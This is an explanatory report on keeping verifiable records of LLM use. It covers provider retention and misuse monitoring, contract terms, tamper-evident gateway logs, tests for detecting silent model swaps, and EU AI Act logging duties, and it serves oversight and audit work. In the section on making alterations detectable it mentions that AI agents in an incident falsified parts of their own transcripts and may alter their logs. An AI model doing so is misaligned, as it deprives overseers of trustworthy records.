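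News that Anthropic would soften its rule leaked the next day. In early September the company announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, designed with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as globally important. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a customer can store the monitoring data in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of that data for signs of serious misuse, such as cyberattacks or stolen credentials, and send any flags to the customer's staff. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storage.

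Thirty-day retention remains the default, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, so Willing's headline overstated this change by describing it as dropping the retention requirement. Eligible customers may use Fable models with zero retention for their own internal business applications, but only as a temporary step towards the new system. Anthropic extended the 30-day default to Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9.

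Anthropic opened Enterprise Frontier Safeguards to eligible customers in a public beta on November 23, according to *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026). It works on Anthropic's platform, both AWS services and Google Cloud, and support for Microsoft Foundry is still to come. When the software detects a pattern of misuse, it creates a "Safety Case" that the customer can download. This file contains no prompts or responses, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026), so the customer's security team has to find the conversations in its own storage. The team then reports back to Anthropic.

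AWS set the temporary exemption on Bedrock to end on December 31, 2026, at least for Fable 5 and 5.1. After that, AWS will again keep all of the exempted customers' traffic for up to 30 days. Customer-controlled storage is planned as part of the new programme.

OpenAI's documentation now lists Private Safety Processing as a configuration for zero-retention customers, who must provide the storage. It allows two exceptions, both of which require OpenAI to notify the customer in writing beforehand. OpenAI can require a particular customer to accept encrypted storage on OpenAI's servers, but its staff may not review the stored content unless the law requires it. Alternatively, OpenAI can keep flagged content and have people read it if that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

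Both companies have accepted that their monitoring can work without their staff reading customers' text, but both have kept automated access to it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out that the provider's software must still decrypt and read the conversations, wherever they are stored. When the article appeared, neither company had published an independent audit of its design.

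The new systems move the most complete record from the provider to the deployer, which could help outside evaluators. A bank that uses customer-controlled storage will have a recent window of its full traffic, which it can sample or share without asking Anthropic. Since the bank controls the storage, it should also be able to copy records it needs for longer. But the bank also now reviews its own alerts. If one of its employees misuses the model, or its assistant breaks into another company's system, the bank decides whether the alert was a false alarm. Anthropic can no longer check that judgement against the text unless the bank supplies it.

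The alerts would not help much with the loan assistant in any case, because the software looks for serious misuse rather than bad credit advice.

### What the EU Data Act adds

European customers have some rights that do not depend on what the provider offers. The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 12, 2025, requires cloud companies to let customers switch to another provider, or to their own machines, and take their data with them. The duty covers "data processing services", which the Act defines broadly as digital services that give customers on-demand access to a shared, scalable pool of computing resources. According to the Act's recitals, these include software sold as a service as well as rented servers.

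The Act doesn't mention model APIs, but they probably qualify, because customers' requests run on shared machines and the capacity available to each customer grows and shrinks with demand. A model provider could argue that its customers buy answers and don't configure computing resources. That argument is weak for Bedrock, where the customer chooses regions, models and capacity. It is somewhat stronger for a simple single-model API, although many ordinary software services give the customer no more control. The Act exempts test versions from these rules and partly exempts services built mainly for one customer, so an assistant that a software firm built specially for the bank might fall outside some of the rules.

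If the Act applies, the customer may take its "exportable data", meaning the input and output data, including metadata, that its use of the service generated directly or indirectly. This excludes anything protected by the intellectual property rights or trade secrets of the provider or of others. The contract must list what the customer can export and may require no more than two months' notice of a switch. The switch should normally take no longer than 30 days, and the customer then has at least 30 more days to retrieve its data. From January 12, 2027, providers may not charge for switching.

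The bank could therefore expect to take its stored conversations, uploaded files and saved responses. It could also argue for taking the prompts and outputs in abuse-monitoring logs, since these are input and output data. The results of the provider's safety filters are the hardest case, because the bank's use generated this metadata but the provider will probably say that it reveals how the filters work.

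The timing makes the right much less useful for an investigation. If the bank gives two months' notice and the provider deletes its logs after 30 days, every log that existed on the day of the notice will be gone before the switch begins. Under zero data retention, there may be no text to export. The contract must also guarantee that the provider erases the customer's data after the retrieval period, so leaving after an incident may cause the provider to delete its copy.

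These rights belong to the customer, so a researcher or a rejected applicant cannot use them to obtain the bank's traffic. The bank can share what it exports, within the limits of privacy law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed looser switching rules for some customised services and smaller providers, so their customers' rights may depend on which version of the Act is in force.

### Clauses a deployer should ask for

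Neither standard terms nor the Data Act guarantees the records an evaluator needs, so a deployer has to negotiate for them, preferably before signing. Because the deployer can log prompts and answers itself, it should concentrate on what only the provider can record, such as the exact model version, changes to the service and the filter results.

An export clause should cover the result of each safety filter on each request, in a machine-readable format. Alerts about serious misuse are not enough to estimate a failure rate. Providers usually refuse to export these results because detailed scores would help attackers find prompts that get past the filters. That concern is legitimate when a provider returns scores instantly to any account, but much weaker when it releases records weeks later, in confidence, to a known customer.

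A contract can set different retention periods for text and metadata. The bank might ask the provider to delete prompts quickly but keep request identifiers, times, model versions and filter results for a year or more. Complaints often arrive after 30 days, and the EU AI Act requires certain logs to be kept for at least six months. Providers may object to the cost or cite the principle that companies should not keep personal data longer than necessary. But Anthropic already keeps safety classifiers' scores for flagged chats for up to seven years and the text for up to two, which suggests that keeping small records longer than conversations is practical.

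The deployer should also ask for notice, with dates, before the provider changes a model, a filter or its data terms. On Bedrock, for example, the setting "provider_data_share" sent text to Anthropic in June but no longer does, though its name is the same and customers did not have to change their configuration. An investigator who looks only at the bank's saved settings could easily be wrong about who received its data in June. The bank should keep dated copies of the provider's terms alongside its logs. Providers resist long notice periods because they may need to fix a security flaw at once, but they can still record an emergency change and report it afterwards.

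The most valuable promise for incidents is that the provider will stop deleting specified records as soon as the customer asks. Without it, if records are deleted after 30 days, a bank that discovers a fault on day 25 has only five days to reach the right department. The clause should name a contact and a response time, and should not depend on a court's preservation order. A provider can reasonably refuse to preserve records of all its traffic, so the customer should identify the accounts and dates it needs. EU banks have some legal support because the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU's law on technology risks in finance, requires their contracts for technology services to oblige the supplier to help when an incident involves its service, either free or at a price agreed in advance.

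DORA also requires contracts for services that support a critical or important function to let the bank, an auditor it appoints and its regulator inspect and audit the supplier. Outside finance, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a data processor to allow audits by the customer or an auditor the customer chooses. These audits check compliance with data protection duties, so the right to one would not by itself entitle anyone to test whether the model gives sound loan advice.

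Cloud companies often offer certificates and reports from their own auditors in place of an inspection. They argue that they can't let thousands of customers search shared systems that hold other people's data. DORA allows the parties to agree on other forms of assurance when an inspection would affect other clients. But a certificate about security controls doesn't show how often a filter missed a harmful answer. One auditor acting for many customers would be a reasonable solution, provided the customers choose the auditor and set the questions.

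The contract needs a separate clause allowing the bank to pass records to an outside evaluator. The bank can usually share its own prompts and the model's outputs, subject to its duties to the people they concern. Material that the provider has marked confidential, such as filter results or incident reports, is harder to share. Providers also commonly forbid using outputs to develop competing models, and an evaluator who trains a small classifier on the bank's transcripts may worry about breaching that rule. The contract should say that evaluation is a permitted use and let the evaluator receive confidential records under the same restrictions as the bank, though the provider may fairly exclude its direct competitors.

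Finally, the deployer should secure the right to publish results. Some database companies have long forbidden customers to publish performance tests without permission. Lawyers call this a DeWitt clause, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose tests in the 1980s displeased the database company Oracle. The usual defence is that badly designed tests mislead buyers. A contract can address this by requiring the publisher to disclose its method in enough detail for others to repeat the test. The provider could also receive the findings a few weeks early to correct errors and repair any security flaw, but letting it veto publication would end the evaluation's independence.

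Few deployers could negotiate all of these terms. Anthropic changed its retention system after consulting many of the largest companies in the United States, which asked mainly for custody of their data and control over who reads it. Anthropic's announcement contains no promise about outside evaluators or publication. A small lender that must accept standard terms will probably get no promise on either, so it has even more reason to turn on its own logging from the first day.

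## Keeping an independent record of inputs, outputs and model versions

A deployer can route every request through software it controls, called a gateway, and keep its own record of what went to the model and what came back. The provider's deletion schedule does not affect this gateway log, so the deployer does not have to depend on the provider's copy.

In the bank example, the loan assistant sends its request to the gateway instead of directly to the provider. The gateway gives the request an identifier, stores a copy, forwards the request to the provider, stores the reply and passes it back to the assistant. It should store the request before forwarding it, so that a record of it remains after a crash. The bank should also keep its API keys (the passwords for the provider's service) only in the gateway. Otherwise a developer can call the model directly, and those calls will be missing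 from the log.

### What to store

The prototype in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) gives each event an identifier, a time, identifiers for the model and the deployment, and a free-form field for details. For the loan assistant, an evaluator would want at least these details:

- the complete request as sent, including the system prompt, retrieved documents, tool descriptions and earlier messages
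- the settings, such as the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words
- the model name that the bank requested and the name that the provider returned
- the product, the region and the provider's own identifier for the request
- the complete reply, including tool calls, errors and refusals
- the version of the bank's own software and prompt templates
- a case number that leads to the officer's decision

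The provider's identifier is easy to overlook, but it lets the provider find its own copy of the exchange while that copy still exists.

Some APIs also return log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to pick each of several tokens (words or parts of words) at each point. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that in March 2025 OpenAI offered them for the top 20 tokens, while Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock offered none. A bank that can get them should store them, because they show how close the model came to giving a different answer.

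### What a gateway misses

The gateway records what the bank and the provider send each other, but the provider can still add its own instructions or change the settings after a request arrives. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) report that providers usually don't document such choices. They found, for example, that one model developer's own service applied a penalty that discourages the model from repeating words.

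The provider's filter results are missing too, so a refusal in the log may have come from the model or from a filter.

The log also doesn't show which of the provider's servers handled a request. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that made Claude's answers worse. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, and nobody detected them for weeks. A customer's log would presumably have shown the same model name for the good and bad answers.

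Many models write out reasoning before they answer, and the provider may withhold it. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues could not monitor two open-weight models on Bedrock because the API hid their reasoning. An evaluator with the bank's log would have the loan recommendation but not the reasoning behind it.

Asking the model to fill these gaps doesn't work. The Asimov's Addendum post reports that ChatGPT, when asked for statistics on the writer's own use, gave 24 active days, while his exported data showed 29. Cai and colleagues gave models from three other developers a system prompt saying they were Meta's LLaMA, and the models usually repeated the claim.

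### Making alterations detectable

Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* notes that whoever controls an ordinary application log can edit it without anyone noticing. The usual remedy is a hash chain. *VCT* (2026), a proposal for verifiable chat transcripts, traces this technique to a scheme by the cryptographers Schneier and Kelsey.

A hash function turns a record of any length into a short string called a digest. Changing one character of the record produces a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two records with the same one. The gateway builds the chain like this:

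1. It starts from a fixed value, such as the word "GENESIS".
2. It joins that value to the first record, hashes the result, and stores this first digest with the record.
3. It joins the first digest to the second record and hashes them together to get the second digest.
4. It continues in the same way, so that every digest depends on all the records before it.

In symbols, hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, n, recordₙ), where H is the hash function and n is the record's position.

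Suppose the second record shows that the assistant recommended refusing a loan, and an employee changes this to "refer to an officer". Anyone who recomputes the chain will get a second digest that differs from the stored one. If the employee replaces that digest too, the third one no longer matches, because the gateway calculated it from the original second digest. To hide the change, the employee has to recompute every later digest.

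Someone with full control of a log can rewrite all of it undetected. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for genetic design, reports this limit in its own log, whose chain exposes accidental damage and tampering by people without special privileges but not a complete rewrite by an administrator.

The bank therefore has to give the latest digest to someone outside its control. For example, the gateway could send it every night to a timestamp authority, which returns a signed statement that the digest existed at that time. RFC 3161 is a common standard for such statements. The authority receives only the digest, so no customer's text leaves the bank. If the employee rewrites the chain a month later, its digests will no longer match the signed ones.

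The bank should also deposit the number of records, because a chain that has lost its last 500 records is still valid, and only an outside copy shows that it was once longer.

Cloud companies offer a ready-made version. AWS's CloudTrail service produces digests for cloud logs, but *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) objects that this requires trusting AWS, which is a problem when AWS is a party to the dispute. The digests may be good enough in a dispute between the bank and a rejected applicant, where AWS has little at stake, but they would be weaker evidence in a dispute over whether AWS itself lost a request.

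An AI agent may also be able to alter its own log. The Help Net Security article recommends signing each entry with a key that the agent doesn't hold. Its author is developing a tool that does this and so stands to benefit from the advice, but the agents in the Hugging Face incident did falsify parts of their transcripts.

A chain can fail verification even if nobody has tampered with it. It will fail, for example, if two requests arrive at the same moment and the gateway attaches both to the same earlier digest. *enclawed* (2026), a security framework for AI assistants, prevents this by adding entries one at a time.

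### Why an intact chain can still be incomplete

A hash chain protects only the records that enter it. If a developer bypasses the gateway, or the software drops requests that time out, the remaining records still form a valid chain. The bank could also alter a reply before hashing it, and the chain would preserve the false version. With nightly deposits, someone has up to a day to rewrite the newest records.

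An investigator has to use sources outside the log to find missing records. Anthropic lets customers export their usage by API key and model, which gives a count to compare with the log. If the provider counted 41,200 requests in March and the bank logged 40,000, the bank has 1,200 to explain, though some may be automatic retries. The investigator can also start from the bank's loan files and look for assisted decisions with no matching log entry. To check the text of inputs and outputs, the investigator needs the provider's copy or one that a user saved.

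### How long to keep the log, and how to limit personal data

Privacy can justify deleting a text log early, since the log will contain incomes, debts and perhaps illnesses. Storage costs rarely do, because a request and reply totalling 5,000 words take up about 30 kilobytes, so a million of them fit in about 30 gigabytes. The bank should keep the text for as long as an applicant can complain or sue, which may be well beyond the six-month minimum the law sets for some systems. It can keep the digests longer, along with metadata such as model names and times.

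The gateway can also replace names and account numbers with codes before it sends a request to the model. The log is then less sensitive but still records exactly what the model received, and the bank can use it to show that the model never received the name. If the bank removes names only from the stored copy, the log no longer matches what the model received, and evaluators can't use it to check whether an applicant's name affected the answer.

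Deleting a record would normally break the chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that controls what AI agents may do and avoids this problem by encrypting the text and chaining only its digest and the decision. When the retention period ends, the system erases the text, keeps the digest and adds an entry recording the erasure. The chain can still be verified, and it still records each decision and its outcome.

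A digest can reveal a short or predictable text. For example, someone who knows that a field contains an income could hash every plausible figure until one matches. The gateway can prevent this by adding a long random value to the text before hashing it, and erasing that value when it erases the text.

### Model names, versions and retirement

A model name in the log may be a dated snapshot, such as "gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07", which refers to one release, or an alias, such as "gpt-5-mini", which the provider can point at a newer release. If the log contains only the alias, an evaluator may unknowingly combine the records of two models.

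OpenAI will shut down that snapshot on December 11, 2026. In a post on the company's forum, *Clarification needed*, a customer asked whether the alias would keep working, which model it would then point to, and whether switching to it was safe. Switching may keep the software running, but it makes it harder to tell which version is in use. The bank should use dated names wherever they exist and log any alias with the name the provider returns.

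OpenAI classes its models as active, deprecated (still usable, but with a shutdown announced) or shut down. In June 2026 it gave developers six months' notice that it would remove three image models. Anthropic gives 60 days' notice, and acknowledges that retiring models deprives researchers who need them for ongoing and comparative studies. In 2025 Microsoft promised to keep generally released models available on Azure for at least one year after release.

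Once a model is retired, requests to it fail. But according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude have their own retirement dates. An evaluator who misses the deadline on one platform can therefore try the others, although their filters and settings may differ.

Some retired models remain in storage. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every publicly released model, and of models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed this but asked what would happen if the company closed, and suggested that it arrange for others to take over the weights.

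Preserving a model's weights does not give outsiders a way to use them. Anthropic hopes to make past models publicly available again but gives no date. It retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, the first model to go through its full retirement process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The Decoder reports that the company kept this model available as an exception because it was popular, and made no similar commitment for future models. Anthropic's reason for not keeping every model available is that operating costs rise roughly in proportion to the number of models it offers. That is a fair objection to keeping them all open to the public, but a much weaker one to running an old model for an investigator for a week.

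### Testing whether an API still serves the same model

Users have only the provider's assurance that a dated name always refers to the same model, and they have long suspected that providers change models without renaming them. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) drew attention to the question. It compared versions of ChatGPT on several benchmarks and found that their behaviour differed. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) object that the study compared versions that were openly different, and note that its approach takes thousands of queries. The 2023 study therefore showed that updates change behaviour, which matters to anyone who uses an alias, but not that a provider had changed a model while keeping its version name.

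*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test of whether an API's replies follow the same distribution as those of a trusted reference, such as a copy of an open-weight model or the same API at an earlier date. The auditor collects replies to the same prompts from both. The null hypothesis is P(y | x) = Q(y | x), where P and Q are the probabilities that the reference and the API, respectively, give reply y to prompt x.

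The test statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It uses a measure of similarity, k, which here counts the positions at which two replies have the same token:

MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]

Here p and p′ are two replies from the reference, q and q′ are two from the API, and E is the average. Suppose two replies from the same source agree at 12 positions on average, for both the reference and the API. If the API serves the reference model, a reference reply and an API reply should also agree at about 12, and the statistic is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If they agree at only 9, it is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. To test whether chance could produce a 6, the auditor can shuffle the replies between the two groups many times and count how often the statistic is at least 6.

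In simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts with about 10 replies each. Their test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against changes such as watermarks and quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save money. In summer 2024, they tested 31 commercial endpoints (services offering a particular model) for four of Meta's Llama models, and 11 differed from Meta's published weights. Perplexity's version of one model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Co-author Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

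A provider can fail such a test without having cheated. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several providers with the randomness turned off, and the replies never exactly matched those from their own copies of the models, probably because of differences in hardware and software. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) traced one apparent failure on the MMD test to a missing space at the start of each reply.

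A provider that wants to cheat can make the substitution harder to detect by mixing models. When Cai and colleagues replaced 20% of a model's replies with those of a quantized copy, the MMD test detected the substitution only about 5% of the time, no more often than it raises false alarms.

Zhu and colleagues designed their test partly to resist this. The auditor sends each prompt to the API once, generates 100 replies to it on a trusted local copy, and scores every reply by how unlikely its words are under the local model. The API reply's rank among the local ones, r, lies between 0 and 1. If the models are the same, the ranks from n prompts should spread evenly over that range, and the Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far they depart from it:

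ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

where r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest rank. Zhu and colleagues averaged the test's power over all rates of substitution. For 4-bit copies of three models it scored between 0.39 and 0.64, beating the MMD test each time. Both tests mostly missed 8-bit copies, with no score above 0.16 on ordinary chat prompts.

Mei and colleagues argue that the null hypothesis is too narrow, because honest providers run the same model with different settings. Their null hypothesis is that some legitimate configuration of the claimed model produced the replies. For each reply they calculate z, which measures how surprising the text is under the claimed model compared with what that model would normally write. They adjust a single temperature for the whole batch to account for most differences in settings, and count the replies with z above 3. A provider fails if the count exceeds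 a threshold set using 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

With 200 requests, this test raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time on each of 26 endpoints that Mei and colleagues had classed as honest. When 10% of replies came from another model, the test's power was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 cases. Adapted versions of the two older tests, held to the same standard, had no power against 10% substitution in short replies. But the new test also almost always missed one substitute, the previous release of the claimed model, running on its developer's own platform and giving long replies. Even with 400 requests and a quarter of the replies substituted, the test detected it only 7% of the time.

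### Monitoring closed models for changes

The tests by Zhu, Mei and their colleagues require the model's weights, so an outside auditor cannot use them on closed models such as Claude or GPT. Instead, the auditor has to compare the API's current outputs with outputs recorded earlier.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues use log probabilities to detect changes in models served through APIs. They send the single letter "x" every hour, request one token, and average each candidate token's log probability over 24 requests. They then calculate the mean absolute difference between these averages in two successive periods. Over more than four months they monitored 189 endpoints and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models and none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They could not confirm these changes. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and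 two declined to give details, though one of the latter, Nebius, said it made changes regularly. The method works only on APIs that return log probabilities, about 23% of those they could reach through the marketplace OpenRouter.

The 2026 method from Chauvin and colleagues needs only the model's output text. It looks for prompts on which the model is almost equally likely to begin with either of two tokens, because even a tiny change to the model tends to make one more likely than the other. The auditor records which first tokens appear and later checks whether the same ones still do. Monitoring 53 endpoints for 23 days revealed eight lasting changes. One coincided with an entry in Together AI's public changelog recording that the company had redirected requests for "Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3" to a different model, Ministral 3 14B. A customer's log could have continued to list the old model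 and its version number.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Replies per test | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | API and reference have the same distribution of replies | About 10 to each of 20–25 prompts | A trusted copy, or earlier replies from the API |
| Zhu and colleagues | API and local copy have the same distribution of replies | 1 to each of 100 prompts | The model's weights |
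| Mei and colleagues | Some legitimate configuration of the claimed model produced the replies | 1 to each of 200 prompts | The model's weights |
| Chauvin and colleagues, 2025 | First-token log probabilities have the same distribution in both periods | 24 single tokens in each period | Log probabilities |
| Chauvin and colleagues, 2026 | The model has not changed since the first sample | 50 at the start and 3 at each check, for each of 5 prompts | Prompts with nearly tied first tokens |

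The 2026 method is the most practical of these for the bank. Checking an endpoint every hour would cost about $0.52 a year at the prices in the study, though a leading model would cost more. If the gateway stores the results with the log, an evaluator can see whether a year of records under one model name probably came from one model or several. The test cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or a new system prompt, so the evaluator would still have to ask the provider what changed.

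When an assistant uses tools, a change in which tools it chooses may matter more than a change in its wording. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the MMD to those choices. The bank could use a similar test to check whether its assistant had started to request credit histories less often.

Stronger proof requires the provider's help. *DiFR* (2025) checks a provider's output against a trusted reference that uses the same random seed. Cai and colleagues favour trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that can certify which software and weights are running. In their trial, using these environments cut throughput by less than 3% under heavy load, so speed is a weak reason to refuse. Providers would still need suitable hardware and a way to publish verifiable identifiers for their models.

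### What nobody can reproduce once a version is gone

Suppose the bank has a complete and unaltered log, but the provider has retired the model. An applicant then claims that the assistant recommended refusing her application because of her name. The log contains her application and the recommendation, but it doesn't show how the assistant would have responded to the same application under another name. Testing that would require the retired model, because its successor might treat names differently.

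The log also contains only one reply to each request, so a recommendation to refuse an application looks the same whether the model would have made it in 95 of 100 attempts or in 5. Stored log probabilities help a little, mostly with the first few words, because each later word depends on the ones before it. Once the model no longer runs, no one can examine its internal layers or test it on kinds of application that the bank never received.

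Preserved weights would solve much of this problem if the provider agreed to run them. The provider would also need the old system prompts, filters and serving software, and even then small differences in hardware could change individual replies. An investigator could then estimate how often the old model would have refused the applicant, but could not recreate the exact event.

The bank can do some of this work before the retirement date. During a 60-day notice period, it could take 200 invented applications, write each under two different names, and collect 20 replies to every version, or 8,000 in all. It should send the applications through the gateway with the live system prompt and settings, and chain and timestamp the results like any other records. This would preserve evidence of how names affect the replies, but not of how age, postcode or any other factor it did not vary affects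 them. A bank that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can keep the weights and software, and test those factors whenever someone raises them.

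## Which logs the EU AI Act requires, and from whom

Deployers that keep gateway logs today usually do so by choice. The EU AI Act will make some logging compulsory, but only for high-risk AI systems, which the Act defines by category in two annexes. Annex III covers uses such as screening job applicants and assessing creditworthiness. Annex I covers products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

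These logging duties have not started. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2, 2028 for AI in Annex I products. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the Act with these changes.

The EU AI Act's rules on keeping logs apply to a system's provider and its deployer. A bank that builds a loan assistant and puts it into service under its own name is both. The rules do not apply to a company that only supplies the underlying model, so they do not cover records that only that company holds.

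### What the system must be able to record

Article 12 is a design rule. A high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must be relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or may have changed substantially
- helping the system provider monitor the system after release
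- helping the deployer monitor the system in operation

The Act lists minimum log contents for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a police database, but not for hiring, credit or any other high-risk use. A remote biometric identification system's logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which inputs produced a match, and who verified the result.

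*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) points out that all three purposes concern the system as a whole. A system provider could therefore log enough to serve those purposes and still be unable to tell which search, tool call or model response decided a contested case. For instance, the bank's loan assistant might log every recommendation but not the retrieved documents that led to it.

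Article 13 requires the system provider to supply instructions for use, which must describe, where relevant, how the deployer can collect, store and interpret the logs. An evaluator should ask for these instructions together with the log, since a log of undocumented codes is of little use.

### Who must keep the logs, and for how long

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs their systems generate automatically, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. Other laws, especially data protection law, can change that period. Financial institutions must keep the logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires. Mahale notes that those record-keeping rules were not designed to show what caused an AI system's output.

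*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) says that providers must design their systems to produce logs and deployers must keep those logs. This summary leaves out Article 19, which requires providers to keep logs too. If a bank's AI assistant runs on a software firm's servers, the firm may well be the better company to ask for the logs.

Logs must be kept for at least six months, while the system provider must keep its technical documentation for ten years. Long after a decision, an authority could still read how the system was supposed to work, but the record of what it did to a particular applicant may be gone. Privacy justifies part of the difference, because a log of loan applications contains far more personal data than design documents do. But where people have a year or more to challenge a decision, a company would struggle to defend six months as a period "appropriate to the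 intended purpose".

### When a log is under a company's control

Both retention duties apply only "to the extent such logs are under their control". The Act doesn't define "control", and no authority has enforced the duties yet because they haven't begun.

A company is best understood to control any log that it can retrieve, delete or order someone else to keep, whoever owns the hardware. A narrower reading would count only the logs on its own machines. Most companies rent their storage, so that reading would exempt most of them from a duty that the Act plainly intends them to have.

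When Amazon Bedrock writes a log to a bank's own account, the bank must keep the log because the bank controls it, even though AWS owns the disks. If a software firm instead hosts the bank's AI assistant and stores the log, the firm must keep it. The bank probably shares that duty if the contract lets the bank export the log or set the deletion date.

The bank and the software firm usually don't control the abuse-monitoring log, because they can't retrieve it or set its deletion date. It also may not count as a log generated by the high-risk system, since another company's service creates it for another purpose. The company that controls it has no duty under Article 19 or 26, because it is neither the provider nor the deployer of the loan assistant.

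A contract can therefore leave no one required to keep a particular record. For example, if the contract gives the customer no access to safety-filter results, the model provider can delete them after 30 days without breaching either article.

Removing the duty to log altogether through a contract is much harder. Suppose a software firm sells a tool that stores nothing and relies on the copy that the model provider keeps for 30 days. Neither the firm nor its customer controls that copy, so neither would clearly breach the duty to keep it. But the firm would probably breach Article 12, which isn't limited to logs the firm controls. Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events that help the firm and its customer monitor it, and a record that neither can read doesn't help them do so.

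The European Commission could settle most of these cases in guidance. The amended Act requires it to issue guidelines on several articles, including Article 26, where the phrase about control appears. The draft guidelines it published in May 2026 cover only which systems count as high-risk (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*). Guidance on the duties themselves is to follow, and it should state that a company controls any log it can retrieve or can instruct a supplier to keep.

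### What suppliers owe the system provider

Article 25(4) is the system provider's best means of getting records from a model provider. The two companies must specify in writing the information, technical access and other help that the system provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The amended text expressly includes AI models and makes breaches of this duty subject to fines. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model.

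A software firm could argue that it needs the exact model version and the filter results to identify risky situations, as Article 12 requires. The model provider could reply that the firm's own log of inputs and outputs is enough. Article 25(4) doesn't resolve the dispute, because it doesn't list logs among what their agreement must cover.

Without such an agreement, a system provider can count on only high-level documentation from the company whose model it uses, while regulators are entitled to a fuller version, according to *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026). Punzi and colleagues worked with a bank's software and compliance teams to turn the Act's technical requirements into 488 questions for the provider of a recruitment tool built on another company's model. A small software firm may not be able to negotiate for the rest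 of the documentation, because model providers have more bargaining power. The AI Office may recommend voluntary model terms for these contracts, but Punzi and colleagues report that it has not published any.

A company can also become a system provider without writing any software. An employer that uses a general chatbot to rank job applicants changes the chatbot's intended purpose. If this makes the chatbot a high-risk system, Article 25 treats the employer as its provider, with all of a provider's duties. The original provider must then give the employer technical documentation, information about known failure modes and targeted access for testing.

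The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A sentence in the chatbot's terms of use could therefore leave the employer with the logging duties and no right to this help. The exception is reasonable from the perspective of the chatbot maker, which can't prepare documentation for every use its customers invent. But Article 25(4) contains no such exception, so the employer could still demand a written agreement with the chatbot maker as a supplier.

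### Monitoring and incident reports

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how its system performs throughout its lifetime. The data may come from deployers or other sources. Deployers must inform the provider of relevant findings, but neither Article 72 nor Article 26 expressly obliges them to share their logs. If a hiring tool runs on the employer's own machines, the provider may learn very little unless their contract provides for sharing records.

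The Act originally required the Commission to set a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026. The amended version instead calls for guidance with a voluntary template, due by September 2, 2027. The European Parliament and Council wanted to let companies adapt monitoring to their own organisation. As a result, no binding template will specify which records a monitoring plan must cover.

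Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so discriminatory rejection of job applicants could qualify. The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused or probably caused the incident, and at most 15 days after learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

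A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider and then the authorities. If it can't reach the provider, the reporting rules apply to the deployer itself, as *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) notes.

After reporting an incident, the system's provider must investigate it. If the investigation would alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, the provider must tell the authorities first. A software firm therefore can't test a new system prompt on the faulty tool, overwrite the old one, and only then inform the authorities.

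This rule restricts investigations that alter the system, but it does not address the routine deletion of logs. It also binds the system provider, so it would not stop a model provider from retiring the model on schedule. Someone who wants to preserve this evidence needs a contract term or an order from an authority.

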